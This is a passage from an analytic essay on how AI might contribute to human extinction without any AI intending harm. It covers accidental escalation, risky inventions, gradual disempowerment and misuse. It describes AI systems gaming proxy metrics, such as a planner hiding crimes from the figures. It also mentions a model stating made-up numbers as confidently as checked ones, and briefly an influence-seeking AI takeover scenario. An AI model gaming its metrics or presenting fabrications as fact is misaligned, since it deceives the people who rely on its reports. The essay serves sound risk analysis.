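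Both sides might want to set $r$ below 1, but a leader who loosened the rules unilaterally would look weak. Critch and Tsimerman give this as the reason nobody stops the escalation, and it is the most believable part of their story, which does not require any AI to be clever.

The last step, to extinction, is much less believable. Even an all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors, as RAND found, and an AI that started the war by mistake would have no reason to look for them. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the drones keep fighting as the people die out. That requires either enormous stocks of weapons or factories that run by themselves, so the scenario again depends on self-sufficiency. Martin avoids this problem with an arms race that produces new biological weapons, drone swarms and nuclear arms before the war begins, but in that scenario AI has helped to invent the weapons as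 well as to fire them. An error in today's nuclear systems could kill billions of people, but extinction would probably require something worse than today's weapons.

### Answers that people act on without understanding

A tool might also give a harmful answer that people carry out in good faith. People have made a similar mistake without AI. From the 1930s, manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators because the gases were cheap, stable and not poisonous. In the 1970s, chemists worked out that the gases were damaging the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Countries agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

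A refrigerator isn't an agent, but the CFCs once used as refrigerants endangered everyone by damaging the ozone layer. They were useful, and this side effect took decades to find. It's encouraging that people noticed in time, though they were also fortunate that the damage was gradual enough to reverse.

AI could make such cases more frequent without making any individual invention more dangerous. Suppose that each new technology adopted worldwide has a one in 100,000 chance of a hidden effect that kills everyone before anyone can correct it. The figure is invented, and the true one may be far lower. With 100 such technologies in a century, the total risk is about 0.1%. With 10,000, it is

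$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.095,$$

or nearly 10%. To keep the total at 0.1%, people would have to make each technology about a hundred times safer, and they would have much less time to examine each one.

They might not be able to check the AI's reasoning either. Experts who tested Mythos 5 on chemistry found that it gave numbers with the same confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or made them up. The experts had to recalculate the numbers to tell which was which. Zhang and colleagues think even experts are losing the ability to judge the models' answers reliably. Testing would catch most of the errors in a hospital or an aircraft factory, but it is much harder for something nobody can try out on a small scale, such as a change to the whole atmosphere.

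AI can also help check inventions for side effects, and a model doing this might have found the ozone problem in an afternoon. This route therefore gets more dangerous only if AI speeds up invention more than checking. Companies do have a stronger commercial reason to pay for invention. Even then, few mistakes could kill every person on Earth. The effect would have to be worldwide, fatal, slow to appear and impossible to reverse, and most harmful products don't meet all four conditions.

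### When nobody intends the harm

In all these cases, someone could point to the moment when things went wrong. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, described a failure with no such moment in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In the first half of the essay, AI makes us much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure, while we improve more slowly at the things we care about. In one of his examples, we get better at reducing reported crimes faster than we get better at preventing crimes.

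Suppose that a city has 100 crimes a month and its police have ten units of effort to spend. Each unit spent on patrols prevents two crimes, and each unit spent on making crimes tedious to report hides five. If the police spend $p$ units on patrols and $d$ on discouraging reports, the number of reported crimes is

$$100 - 2p - 5d.$$

An ordinary police chief who thinks only of patrols reduces both actual and reported crimes to 80. A powerful planning system told to minimise reported crime puts all ten units into discouraging people from reporting crimes. The official figure falls to 50, but the number of crimes stays at 100, so the better planner leaves the city worse off than the chief does while appearing more successful.

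People can usually correct a bad measure, as Facebook did when it stopped maximising clicks. Christiano worries that the correction will eventually depend on measures too. Voters judge the police by the crime figures, and investors judge a company by its accounts. If AI systems are shaping all these figures, people's information about what needs correcting becomes less and less reliable. Each system is doing its assigned job, and none needs to copy itself or resist being switched off.

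(The second half of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, and it ends in a sudden breakdown. That is a story about agents, and the argument about tools doesn't depend on it.)

In a broader account, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Besides voting, people can influence rulers by threatening to strike, emigrate or refuse to fight. If AI does the work and the fighting, people lose this leverage even if no law changes. The losses also reinforce one another, since companies with few human workers can use their wealth to influence laws that might have protected workers.

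Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Their governments need less from their citizens and are often less responsive to them. But Norway has a lot of oil and is still a healthy democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. Citizens' leverage may matter less once good institutions exist, and many countries have them now.

Another objection is that people own the AI companies, so they could live on the profits instead of wages. That would work as long as courts enforced their ownership, but courts are among the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues expect to drift away from human interests. I think a better objection is that people could ask AI advisers they trust to warn them about what was happening, since a population with excellent advice would be harder to mislead than any in history.

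 Advice is less use, though, when every company and country would fall behind by acting on it alone.

Neither account ends in extinction. In the first half of Christiano's essay, humanity spreads through the stars, but human values are only one weak influence among many. Kulveit and colleagues count the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe whether or not people die. An argument that this loss would lead to extinction needs a further step.

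Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which nobody intends to kill. Robots become legal persons, take over most work and outnumber human voters. Solar panels then earn more than crops, so machines cover the farmland with panels. Pollution that doesn't harm machines builds up, and most of the remaining people starve.

This could happen only if almost nobody with resources was willing to spend even a little on keeping people alive. If supporting one person costs $1,000 a year, supporting 8.1 billion people costs $8.1 trillion, about 8% of a $100 trillion world economy. If machines made the economy a hundred times larger, the same support would take less than 0.1% of it. A few sympathetic owners or a single surviving welfare law might be enough. The true cost would be higher, because machines would compete for land and drive up the price of food. Even so, the loss of political influence doesn't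 by itself explain such widespread indifference.

This route also requires machines that can do without people, because any workers the robots still needed could go on strike. So it requires no motive to harm, but the economy as a whole must still have the self-sufficiency that sceptics demand. An economy that poisoned the planet while it still needed human workers would be an exception, and people might not need AI to build one.

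Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, mention the odd possibility that people could prevent their extinction at every point but never do. Gradual disempowerment might begin this way. Each step would be reversible when people took it and would bring cheaper goods or better services, so people might never find a good time to stop.

### An AI threat or a human one

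If a cult used an AI to design a disease, most people would blame the cult. But blame and causation are separate matters. An arsonist is to blame for a fire, and a city still has good reason to control the sale of petrol. What matters for policy is how much the AI changes the risk:

$$\Delta = P(\text{extinction with AI}) - P(\text{extinction without AI}).$$

Suppose engineered diseases have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction this century without AI. If AI helped attackers enough to triple that risk, and helped defenders enough to bring it back down to 2 in 1,000, AI's net contribution would be 1 in 1,000. With better defences, the contribution could be negative, and Critch and Krueger point out that safe AI could automate many measures against other catastrophes. In RAND's greenhouse-gas scenario, AI's contribution might be close to zero because people could make the gases without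 AI, so calling the scenario an AI threat would be misleading even if an AI ran the factory.

A sceptic can still reserve the term "AI threat" for an AI that acts for itself. Misuse would then count as a human threat, and AI systems with no will of their own would pose no AI threat. But people could not infer from this how likely they are to die, which is what most of them want to know.

The label matters more for choosing a remedy. Making AI systems follow instructions more faithfully helps against a system with its own goals, but it also makes AI more useful to a murderer. Misuse calls for limits on who can use the most capable models, and for models that refuse some requests. An AI that raises false alarms needs better testing and a person with time to overrule it. These measures would do little about an economy in which people slowly become unnecessary, where the remedies are mostly political.

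Some remedies don't depend on the label. Even sceptics such as Richards and colleagues expect that nearly everyone can agree to keep autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command.
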